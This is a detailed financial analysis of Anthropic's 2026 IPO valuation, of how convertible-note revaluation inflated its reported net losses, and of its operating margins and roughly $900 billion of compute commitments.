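One difference is that Anthropic is much larger than Palantir. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about twice what Palantir expects for the whole year. Growing tenfold would bring Palantir to around $80 billion of yearly revenue, but it would take Anthropic from its May run rate to $470 billion, more than either Apple or Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in last year. Investors pay high multiples because they expect years of growth, and a company that is already large has less room to grow. So far, though, size has not held Anthropic back. Its second-quarter revenue was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while Palantir's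 rose by 93%.

Palantir and Anthropic differ more in profit. Palantir earned $1.07 billion in the second quarter, according to *Palantir Crushes Q2 Expectations* (2026), which is a margin of 55%. A revenue multiple equals the profit margin times the price-earnings ratio, so Palantir's multiple of 56 implies a price-earnings ratio of about 100. At that same very high ratio, Anthropic would need a margin of about 42% to reach 43 times revenue, far above its margin in 2026.

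Nebius is closer to Anthropic in this respect because it also spends heavily on AI hardware. It spent about $5.7 billion on equipment and data centres in the quarter, roughly ten times its revenue, and ServerNews' *Неооблако Nebius Аркадия Воложа увеличило выручку на 454 %* (2026) reports a net loss of $190 million. But Nebius sells the computing power that AI developers like Anthropic have to buy. A shortage that lets Nebius raise its prices increases its revenue but would also raise developers' costs, so Nebius's high multiple is weak evidence for what a developer is worth.

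Anthropic's multiple of 43 would have been well above that of OpenAI, its closest competitor. In June, PitchBook put OpenAI at 26 to 34 times annualised revenue and Databricks, a data and AI software company, at about 25. It put Elon Musk's AI company xAI at 78, but that value came from a merger with SpaceX, not from an outside investor.

### The argument that 30 times revenue gives $3 trillion

The backer who gave the Financial Times the $3 trillion figure based it on growth of 800% a year. Vested Finance explains that the backer applied the multiple of 30 to the forecast run rate of $100 billion.

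The growth rate was a reasonable description of the past, since Anthropic's run rate rose roughly 800%, from a little over $5 billion in early September 2025 to $47 billion. It is less reasonable as a forecast, because the third quarter's 47% growth would compound to about 360% if it continued for a year.

The argument also counts some growth twice, because the 800% growth rate is the reason for a high multiple and the $100 billion run rate already includes several months of that growth. An investor who uses December's run rate should choose a multiple that reflects only the growth after December. Palantir's multiple of 53 is based on expected revenue for the whole of 2026, including the slower early months. Thirty times the equivalent figure for Anthropic, about $55 billion, is $1.65 trillion.

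The backer seems to have chosen a multiple of 30 by starting from multiples like Palantir's and adjusting down. The accounts of the interview don't include a calculation of Anthropic's future profit. With a mature profit margin of 30%, a price of 30 times revenue is 100 times earnings.

### SpaceX and the largest technology companies

SpaceX is the closest match in size. It went public in June at $1.765 trillion, 94.5 times its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, and closed its first day at 112.7 times, by AllMind's calculation. Anthropic looked cheaper in AllMind's comparison, at 37 to 43 times revenue, because its multiple used a run rate while SpaceX's used revenue from the previous full year. On the previous full year's revenue, Anthropic's multiple at $2 trillion is 435. AllMind relied on public documents, which did not yet include Anthropic's revenue for that year.

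The multiple of 435 is hardly fairer, because it uses 2025 revenue and Anthropic multiplied its sales within months. Expected 2026 revenue is a better basis for comparing the two companies. SpaceX traded at 41.6 times its expected 2026 revenue in August, and Anthropic would have been at about 36 times. SpaceX's multiple fell from 94.5 to 41.6 almost entirely because the revenue measure changed, since its shares were trading above the offer price in early September.

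The largest technology companies have steady profits, so the full formula applies to them. The table uses the market values and yearly results that Gerut reported in August. Palantir's row uses its second-quarter results multiplied by four.

| Company | Revenue multiple | Profit margin | Price-earnings ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 23 | 56% | 42 |
| Alphabet | 11 | 33% | 34 |
| Apple | 11 | 27% | 40 |
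| Palantir | 56 | 55% | 101 |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, yet it traded at 23 times revenue, about half the multiple proposed for Anthropic. Palantir traded at 56 times revenue with almost the same profit margin as Nvidia, so nearly all of the difference between their multiples comes from investors paying more for each dollar of Palantir's profit.

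A value of $2 trillion is 10 to 10.5 times the projected 2028 revenue that the bankers use for Anthropic. Alphabet and Apple trade at close to that multiple of revenue they have already earned. Buyers at $2 trillion would therefore be treating Anthropic as if it already had its 2028 sales and a margin somewhere near Apple's. They would also earn no return for the two-year wait unless the value rose further.

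### Modest for the growth, or measured against overpriced shares

The argument that 43 times revenue was modest rests on Anthropic's growth. In May, in *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz compared companies' valuations as multiples of their expected revenue over the next 12 months. He put Palantir at 49 times revenue with 62% growth, Cloudflare at 23 times with 29% growth, and Anthropic at 17 times with 165% growth. Dividing each multiple by the percentage growth rate gives about 0.8 for Palantir and Cloudflare and 0.1 for Anthropic. At a $2 trillion valuation, using Tunguz's revenue estimate of about $50 billion, Anthropic's ratio would have been about 0.24.

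His forecast for Anthropic also proved cautious. He assumed a run rate of $80 billion at the end of 2026, which the company passed in October. Anthropic's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion at the first trade on 19 November, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Tops $2 Trillion Market Cap After IPO Debut* (2026). That was about 25 times the latest run rate, and after five months of growth the valuation looked much less extreme than it had in August.

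However, the growth ratio has limits because it uses one year's growth as a guide to all later years, and growth of 165% is much less likely to last than growth of 29%. At 0.8 points of multiple for each point of growth, Anthropic would have a multiple of about 130 and a value of $6.5 trillion. Tunguz himself thought the lower multiple was rational. He cited Anthropic's large capital needs, uncertain eventual margins and uneven growth, as well as the risk of new AI regulation.

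The opposing case is that the comparison companies were too expensive. Wang notes that Palantir is one of the most expensive stocks on Wall Street, and 43 would have looked very high next to the multiples of Nvidia and Alphabet. The multiples were also unstable. Cloudflare's rose from 23 in May to 41.6 in August. The two figures use slightly different revenue periods, but at 29% growth that explains only a small part of the rise. According to AllMind, shares in Cerebras, an AI chip maker that went public in May, gained 68% on their first day, had lost all of that gain by 2 September, and closed about 14% above the offer price two days later. Wang adds that worry about AI spending had already pulled down several of the comparison stocks.

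Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, argue more broadly that the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn looks like a bubble. They held the same view after reading Anthropic's prospectus when it became public. If they are right about the sector, AI companies valued by comparison with one another will all be overpriced. Their argument is about spending, though, so it applies less well to Palantir, which is very profitable.

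The evidence supports a limited version of the backers' claim. When revenue multiples are calculated the same way, Anthropic's at $2 trillion was no higher than those investors were already paying for several slower-growing companies. But those companies may have been overpriced too. If Palantir traded at the Nasdaq 100's average of 34 times past earnings, its revenue multiple would be about 19 instead of 56. Nineteen times Anthropic's annualised second-quarter revenue is about $880 billion, less than the company's valuation in its Series H round in May.

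## Why the 2025 net loss was $42 billion

Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $41.97 billion, about nine times its revenue for the year, according to Prokerala's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). About $8 billion of the loss came from running the business. The other $34 billion was a fair-value charge, a non-cash loss that a company records when something it owes becomes more valuable. Anthropic owed money on notes that could convert into its shares, so the notes became more valuable when the share price rose sharply.

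Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, Dina reported, on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, mostly for computing power. In 2024, the operating loss was $2.98 billion but the net loss was roughly $8 billion, a fifth of the 2025 figure, so revaluation had probably begun to affect the results by then.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a calculation by The Information that the 2025 loss would have been $7.7 billion without the note charge, which puts the charge at about $34.3 billion. The $7.7 billion is about $0.4 billion less than the operating loss, so Anthropic must have had about that much other income, probably interest on its cash.

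### How a convertible note produces a loss

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on terms the two sides agree on at the start. The lender takes the shares if the company does well, and can still ask for the money back if it does badly.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through an interest-free note that converts into shares at $10 each. The lender can claim either $1 billion in cash or 100 million shares.

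1. The company receives $1 billion in cash and records a liability of $1 billion.
2. A year later, new investors pay $50 a share. The lender's right to 100 million shares is now worth $5 billion.
3. The company carries the note at fair value, meaning the price at which it could change hands today. It therefore raises the liability from $1 billion to $5 billion.
4. It books the $4 billion increase as a loss. It pays nothing, and its cash balance stays the same.

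If the shares then fell to $30, the liability would shrink to $3 billion and the company would book a $2 billion gain, also without receiving any cash. Under fair-value accounting, the reported result therefore moves in the opposite direction to the share price.

US accounting rules allow many companies with convertible notes to carry them at roughly the amount borrowed, in which case a rising share price causes no loss. A private company that uses fair value instead has no market price, so it has to estimate one, usually from its latest funding round. A large round at a much higher price can therefore produce a large charge.

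Suppose the lender in the example now converts its debt into shares, when the whole company is worth $50 billion and other holders own 900 million shares. The company issues 100 million new shares to the lender, and the $5 billion liability disappears without any cash payment. The $4 billion loss stays in the company's past results.

The other shareholders lost nothing on the day of conversion. Before it, they owned all the shares of a company worth $50 billion before its $5 billion debt, so their stake was worth $45 billion, or $50 a share. Afterwards, they owned 90% of the same company without the debt, and that stake was also worth $45 billion. Their cost had built up earlier, as the share price rose while the lender's claim stayed at 100 million shares.

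With an ordinary $1 billion loan, the other holders would have had $49 billion, ignoring interest. The convertible note leaves them $4 billion worse off, an amount equal to the charge.

If the company had instead sold 100 million new shares at $10, it would have received the same $1 billion, and the other holders would have ended up with the same 90%, worth $45 billion. But it would have booked no loss, because companies don't normally revalue shares they have already issued. The size of a net loss like Anthropic's therefore depends heavily on the legal form in which the company raised its money.

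### Who held Anthropic's notes, and on what terms

Amazon is the best-documented holder because, as a listed company, it has to report its investments. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, says Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. By 31 March 2026 it held about $42.2 billion of notes and $32 billion of nonvoting preferred stock, according to *Amazon’s Anthropic Stake Skyrockets As the AI Startup Heads for an IPO* (2026), which cites Amazon's quarterly filing. Together these were worth more than nine times what Amazon had invested.

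Google, by contrast, held roughly 14% of Anthropic in straight equity, Fortune reported in June. That stake was worth about $135 billion at the Series H valuation. The shares gained value for the same reason as Amazon's notes, but a rise in the value of shares causes no charge in Anthropic's accounts.

Anthropic's revaluation charges also cover derivative liabilities and SAFEs (simple agreements for future equity), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026). A derivative liability is an obligation whose size depends on another price, such as a promise to issue shares later at a price agreed now. A SAFE gives an investor who pays today the right to shares later, usually when the company next raises money. Like a convertible note, both can become more expensive for the company as its shares rise.

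The terms of Amazon's notes are only partly public. In June, Fortune described the conversion terms as undisclosed. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic published many of its financing contracts with the October prospectus but blacked out several conversion prices. SEC rules allow this for information that a company treats as confidential and not material. Without those prices, outsiders can't recalculate the charge as they can in the invented example. The contracts do cap Amazon's stake at 12%.

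More is known about an agreement with Broadcom, the chip company that leases AI hardware to Anthropic. Since 31 March 2026, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of quarterly rent, so Anthropic receives no cash for them. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. Over five years, $1 billion of these notes would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or about $1.90 billion at 13%. The agreement came too late to affect the 2025 loss, but it probably affects the 2026 result.

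### What became of the notes

In the summer, capefearadvisors wrote that Amazon's notes were already turning into nonvoting preferred stock before the IPO. The Anthropic prospectus describes Class N common stock, which has the same economic rights as the shares sold to the public but almost no votes. Its holders are "primarily strategic business partners", and the shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon's preferred stock most likely became Class N stock at the listing.

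Mowshowitz wrote in late October that the notes were "already de facto converted". That may fairly describe where they were heading, but Anthropic booked another large charge on its convertible notes in the third quarter, so at least some were still on its books after June. A company normally revalues a note one last time when the note converts, so if any were outstanding until the IPO, the fourth-quarter accounts may include one more large charge, based on a share price near $83.

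After conversion, these notes can cause no further losses. The Broadcom agreement is separate and could go on affecting results.

### The first nine months of 2026

Anthropic's net loss grew to $80.748 billion in the first half of 2026. Of that, $72.4 billion came from revaluing the notes and similar instruments, which the company attributed mainly to its higher valuation. The operating loss was $693 million, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026).

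Those two items leave about $7.7 billion unexplained. Most accounts of the filing cover only those two, but Parekh found another $8.8 billion that Anthropic booked as "other expense", from fair-value accounting on its note purchase agreements. The $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments that Franzen found in the cash-flow statement is almost certainly the same item.

In a note purchase agreement, a company commits to issuing notes later on terms it fixes now. If those terms include a conversion price set before a big rise in the share price, the agreement is valuable to the lender even before the company issues any notes, and the company may have to book that value as an expense. Broadcom's agreement dates from two months before the Series H, so it could well account for part of the $8.8 billion. This is hard to confirm because the prices are blacked out.

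The $8.8 billion is about $1.1 billion more than the gap, so Anthropic must have had roughly that much other income, most likely from interest. Its cash and short-term investments rose from $20.28 billion to $131.7 billion during the half-year. At 4% a year, the average of those two balances would earn about $1.5 billion in six months, or somewhat less if much of the money arrived late in the period, as the Series H funding did.

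Nolan reported a third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Adding the first half brings the net loss for the first nine months of 2026 to about $104 billion. In the table, the nine-month row and the last column are calculated from the reported figures.

| Period | Net loss | Operating loss | Difference, mostly revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about $13 billion | $2.1 billion | about $11 billion |
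| All of 2025 | $42.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $33.9 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $80.7 billion | $0.7 billion | $80.1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $23.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $22.7 billion |
| First nine months of 2026 | about $104 billion | $1.3 billion | about $103 billion |

Between 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, the operating loss fell by more than four-fifths while the net loss more than doubled.

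The 2026 charge was also larger because the notes were worth more when the year began. Their estimated fair value tripled in 2025, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion* (2026). If that year's $34.3 billion charge accounted for the whole increase, the notes went from about $17 billion to about $51 billion. Any new notes issued during the year would make both figures somewhat higher. On these figures, if the share price had doubled, it would have added about $17 billion to the liability at the start of 2025 and about $51 billion at the start of 2026.

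### How headlines reported the losses

News outlets put different 2025 losses in their headlines, even when they drew on the same Reuters report. Deutscher led with the $8 billion operating loss, while Dina's headline gave the $42 billion net loss and explained the charge in the line below.

News outlets differed more in how they reported the first-half loss. KSL and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) carried the same Reuters story under nearly the same headline, which gave only the net loss. The story mentioned the $72 billion charge a few sentences in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, put revenue and the net loss side by side, which could suggest that Anthropic had spent about $97 billion to earn $16.3 billion. Radar Digital (2026) put the accounting adjustment in its headline, so people who read only the headline still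 learned the main fact.

The most misleading headline, on a story by Quasim (2026), linked the $80.7 billion loss to a surge in spending on AI infrastructure. Infrastructure costs rose by $6.6 billion, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, while the net loss grew by about $68 billion. The operating loss shrank because revenue rose by much more than infrastructure costs.

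In November, ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that "losses continue". Anthropic had both an operating loss and a net loss in the quarter covered, but it had made an operating profit in the second quarter, so only the run of net losses was uninterrupted. Rijo led with the $567 million operating loss for the same quarter, when the net loss was 41 times larger.

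### Reading the net loss as money spent

Anthropic's net losses were far larger than the cash it used. They totaled $122.7 billion for 2025 and the first half of 2026. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion over its whole history, according to Parekh, and it still had $131.7 billion. It had therefore spent only about $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources besides fundraising.

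This mistake matters most when someone estimates how long a company's money will last. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. Yet dividing $131.7 billion by the net loss for that half suggests that the company would run out of money in less than ten months.

Anthropic still had an operating loss for the half under standard accounting rules, so Mowshowitz goes a little too far in citing its positive cash flow as evidence that it is profitable. Anthropic attributed the improvement in cash flow partly to the timing of payments from customers and to suppliers. Cash flow will also become a less complete measure of Anthropic's costs as it pays rent with Broadcom notes, which add to its debt instead of reducing its cash.

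### Treating the charge as costless

The charge matters even though no cash left the company. Amazon invested $8 billion and by March had a stake worth about $74.2 billion. If Anthropic had borrowed the $8 billion through ordinary loans, its other shareholders would have had most of that $66.2 billion gain.

The cost is easier to see as ownership. At the contractual cap of 12%, Amazon's stake would be worth about $180 billion at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion. By comparison, an investor who put $8 billion into the Series H got about 0.8% of the company. (Amazon also took part in the Series H, so the notes alone may account for less than the full 12%.)

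That comparison uses hindsight. Nobody offered Anthropic a $965 billion valuation in 2023, and an ordinary lender might have refused a young company with heavy losses or charged it a very high rate. Amazon accepted the risk that Anthropic would fail. The charge measures how well the deal turned out for the lender, not whether it was a bad deal for Anthropic at the time.

Founders, employees and earlier investors bore most of the cost, because they owned Anthropic while the notes were gaining value. Someone who bought shares at $83 in November owns a smaller part of the company per share than they would have without the notes. But they also paid less per share, because investors had set that price knowing that the notes would become shares.

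Amazon recorded gains that correspond to Anthropic's cost, though the amounts don't match from quarter to quarter. According to AllMind, Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic investment by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon's net income fell slightly in the third quarter, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic. Yet Anthropic booked a large charge in that same third quarter. This is probably because Amazon raises the value of its preferred stock when a new share sale sets a price, while Anthropic has to estimate the value of its notes every quarter.

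### Counting the same cost twice

An investor valuing Anthropic has to count the notes exactly once. The investor can either subtract them from the company's value as debt and leave the new shares out of the share count, or treat them as shares and subtract nothing. Both methods give the same answer in the invented example, where the business is worth $50 billion.

| Treatment of the note | Value of the shares | Number of shares | Value per share |
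|---|---|---|---|
| As a debt | $45 billion | 900 million | $50 |
| As shares | $50 billion | 1 billion | $50 |
| As both | $45 billion | 1 billion | $45 |

The last row is wrong because the lender can't have both the $5 billion and the 100 million shares. An investor who makes this mistake undervalues each share by 10%.

The same thing happens when someone subtracts the charge, since the charge is only the rise in the debt. Subtracting the $4 billion charge from the $50 billion and dividing by 1 billion shares gives $46 a share. For Anthropic, a share count that includes the converted notes already accounts for the $34 billion charge in 2025 and the $72.4 billion charge in 2026, so it would be a mistake to lower the valuation for those charges as well.

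Forecasts can make this error less obviously. An analyst who projects the 2025 net loss forward assumes that Anthropic will keep booking charges for notes that have become shares, and then divides the result among shareholders who include the former lenders. The operating loss is the better starting point because it comes from costs that continue after the notes are gone.

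## Operating results and the cost of computing power

Anthropic had an operating loss, which excludes the fair-value charge, of $8.06 billion in 2025. In 2026 it had an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter, an operating profit of $974 million in the second and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo reports the second- and third-quarter figures. The first-quarter figure is calculated from the second-quarter profit and the first-half loss of $693 million, which Rijo also reports.

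The table splits operating costs into compute and everything else. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts compute and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion in the third quarter, up about 77% from the second. The split for the first quarter, the figures for the second half of 2025 and the whole "other costs" column come from subtraction.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Other operating costs | Operating result | Compute as a share of revenue |
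|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $2.3 billion | $1.0 billion | –$2.1 billion | about 200% |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.4 billion | $5.0 billion | $4.4 billion | –$5.9 billion | about 146% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | –$1.7 billion | about 71% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $5.0 billion | +$1.0 billion | 48% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $7.7 billion | –$0.6 billion | 58% |

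*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the improvement up to June to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Anthropic rents computing power before it knows how much customers will use. If they use more than it expected, the same rent supports more sales and the margin rises quickly, but only while there is spare capacity. Of each extra dollar of revenue, about 32 cents went to extra compute in the second quarter and 79 cents in the third.

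### Serving customers, training models and paying staff

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering a service. That cost includes the compute that runs models for customers but not the compute used to develop new ones, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money if it spends heavily on research.

Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies a gross margin of about 85%. He puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion. Together these come to $12.1 billion, well above the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on all compute in that half, so the $9.7 billion is probably the whole research budget, including researchers' pay. In that case, research accounted for at least $6.5 billion of the compute spending, or nearly three-quarters.

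The 85% gross margin should also be treated with some caution. Kahn says the cost of serving customers rose 135% in a year, which implies it was about $1 billion in the first half of 2025. It therefore fell from 88 cents per dollar of revenue to 15 cents a year later. A steep fall is believable, because Anthropic advertises a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency on its IPO website. But in September Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, who was working without the accounts, told Morningstar that he estimated the margin at 44% and that it had to reach 70% to justify a $2 trillion price. Companies also have some freedom in where they book compute for free users or internal testing, and booking it under research raises the gross margin but leaves the operating margin unchanged.

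Costs other than compute came to $7.7 billion in the third quarter, or about $5.7 billion without the donation charge described below. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so the lower figure is more than $1 million per employee that quarter. Much of it must therefore have gone to things other than pay, perhaps marketing or the cut that cloud companies take on sales. Stock awards were probably a little over $1 billion.

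### Short-term compute and donations in the third quarter

Operating costs rose by $6.9 billion between the second and third quarters, while revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Compute accounted for $4.3 billion of the increase in costs.

Deutscher reports that Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Over the summer, it needed more than it had booked, and it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of the quarter's compute bill. Anthropic says this short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

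The $5 billion is the full price of computing power that Anthropic rented, though Deutscher calls it a charge, which makes it sound like a one-off on top of normal costs. Without that computing power, the company would have had to serve fewer customers or do less research. Anthropic could have avoided only the premium over the long-term price, which it describes only as significant. If short-term compute cost twice as much as compute under multi-year contracts, the same capacity would have cost $2.5 billion under those contracts, and Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. A 13% premium would be enough to account for the whole operating loss.

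Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) describes this as a scheduling problem in which customers can be ready before the cheaper capacity is. Buying expensive capacity then keeps those customers but lowers the profit on each extra unit of work. According to Nolan, Anthropic expects the problem to ease as its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct, comes online and replaces short-term rentals.

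The other unusual cost was a $2.0 billion charge for Anthropic's programme to match its employees' donations to charity. The charge is non-cash, which suggests that Anthropic gives or promises shares. That would reduce existing shareholders' ownership by about 0.13% at the IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. That is a margin of 8.5%, almost the same as the second quarter's 8.4% (assuming that quarter had no similar large charge). Compute rose by ten percentage points as a share of revenue, but the remaining costs grew by only about 13% while revenue grew by 47%, which offset the increase. Anthropic would also have made a profit instead of a loss, even with the donations, if compute had stayed at 48% of revenue.

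### What the adjusted margin leaves out

Before the third-quarter accounts came out, Bloomberg reported an adjusted operating margin of 11% (about $1.8 billion) for the quarter, a figure that Mowshowitz repeats. The amended prospectus gives 15% (about $2.5 billion), down from 19% in the second quarter. The earlier figure may have been preliminary or based on a narrower definition, so the filed one is better to use.

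Anthropic's adjusted operating income excludes stock-based pay and charitable contributions. In the third quarter these totaled about $3.1 billion, the difference between the $567 million loss and the $2.5 billion adjusted profit. Donation matching accounted for $2.0 billion, so stock-based pay and any other charitable contributions were about $1.1 billion, roughly the same as in the second quarter.

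Leaving out the donations is reasonable if they don't recur, but stock pay is a continuing expense. An engineer who receives $300,000 in cash and $300,000 in shares costs the owners $600,000, and the adjusted figure includes only the cash. The adjusted figure still helps show the effect of compute prices, since its drop from 19% to 15% came largely from short-term compute.

Neither the plain nor the adjusted operating margin includes interest. The omission will matter more if Anthropic pays much of its chip rent with Broadcom's notes. At 9%, the full $42 billion of notes would add about $0.9 billion of interest a quarter in the first year.

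### From $518 billion to $900.9 billion

KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* breaks down the total in the September draft of the prospectus: $161.2 billion for equipment leases tied to Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion for the chip maker AMD. These add up to $518.2 billion.

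The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion, and the one of 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. Unlike the September total, the November totals count all of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, including contracts signed after September. The $377 billion increase over five weeks therefore does not consist entirely of new commitments.

Some of the increase comes from larger contracts. Google's minimum rose by about $10 billion, Microsoft's by $13.5 billion and the limit on spending with xAI, now called SpaceXAI, by $36 billion. Nscale and Lambda, which rent out AI chips, account for another $86 billion. That leaves about $230 billion of the increase. Deutscher mentions a deal with Oracle worth more than $100 billion, and much of the rest may be for data centres that Anthropic plans to build itself.

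The table shows the largest agreements with published terms. The terms for the smaller suppliers come from National Business Daily's *Anthropic披露巨额算力采购承诺* (2026), a Chinese report on the October filing. The other terms come from Sean, Zinner and KSL.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion before interest | Five years | Only after a default |
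| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
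| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | To 2033 | Not published; fees start on delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | To 2034 | Not published; fees start on delivery |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Not published |

The $900.9 billion excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic estimates it will pay under agreements without a fixed price, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of this seems to be for extra capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Including these payments would bring the total to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

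### The Google clause and the right to cancel

Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033. "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," the company wrote in the draft prospectus. If it bought only $100 billion of services by then, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion and get nothing in return, subject to certain adjustments and exceptions. Amazon's contract has a similar clause.

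Sean calculates that, spread evenly, Google's minimum is about $16.5 billion a year and Amazon's is $11 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, so the clauses would cost it much only if it shrank a good deal or moved most of its work to other suppliers. Moving the work is the more realistic possibility, and the clauses make it expensive to switch to a supplier with better or cheaper chips because Anthropic would pay both suppliers.

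In the September draft, about 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The four contracts with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft make up almost exactly that share, and the two with xAI and AMD make up the rest. In the November total, $213.8 billion is in agreements that one side can end or that take effect only if certain conditions are met. Radar Digital notes that some of those conditions apply to the suppliers, which may still need financing, a site or regulatory approval. Part of this money might therefore never be spent because the capacity might never be built.

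SpaceXAI's contracts give Anthropic the most freedom. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, they will cost about $3.1 billion a month. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly the cost of all Anthropic's compute in the third quarter. But the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, out of a possible $120.5 billion. SpaceXAI can also give notice, and Anthropic would then have three months to replace a large block of capacity.

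It is not clear how Anthropic's totals treat these contracts. Only $4.3 billion of the payments due by September 2027 is in the $213.8 billion group. SpaceXAI's fees for the six months after March would be $18.6 billion, so most of them can't be in that group. Anthropic may count them as firm because it can't yet cancel, in which case it could avoid more than $213.8 billion in payments. Or it may leave the later fees out of the total.

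### Payments due, revenue and cash

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its compute commitments before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Dividing the payments in each period by its length gives a rough yearly schedule.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
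| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

The averages hide the peaks, especially in the last row, since several of the largest contracts end between 2033 and 2036.

The $70.7 billion due in the first year is slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion and less than its October run rate of $81 billion. It is also about 80% more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter spending on compute. If other costs stay at $5.7 billion a quarter and the payments cover all the compute Anthropic needs, the company will break even with about $93 billion of revenue over those 12 months. That is about 15% above the October run rate, which doesn't look difficult for a company whose run rate grew by 14% in October alone. But its other costs and its need for compute will probably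 both rise.

Anthropic's revenue would have to grow much more to cover computing payments in the years after that. Payments of $117 billion a year are nearly three and a half times its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026. They equal about 60% of the $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue that the company projects for 2028, close to the share it spent on computing in the third quarter, when it made a loss. Including the estimated payments outside the total would raise the 2028 share.

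Anthropic has a lot of cash to cover a shortfall. At the end of September it held $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, and it could borrow another $14.8 billion under a credit line. It then received, before fees, $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven companies, most of them chip or cloud companies (Anthropic, 2026). The cash, investments and new money total about $249 billion, which would cover the compute commitments until about the spring of 2029 if Anthropic had no revenue and no other costs.

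Cirrone and Chu (2026) note in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills* that the IPO money covers the first year of compute costs and that later payments are harder to cover. Their figure of $81.3 billion excludes the private sale and the extra shares that the underwriters bought. Including these raises the total to $117.6 billion, but their point still holds because that is about one year of payments at the average rate for 2028 to 2030.

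Anthropic's cash from operations was small in comparison, at $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. That is enough to pay its current costs but not to save up for much larger ones. Anthropic will have to pay for the rise in commitments with revenue growth, the money it has just raised, or further fundraising.

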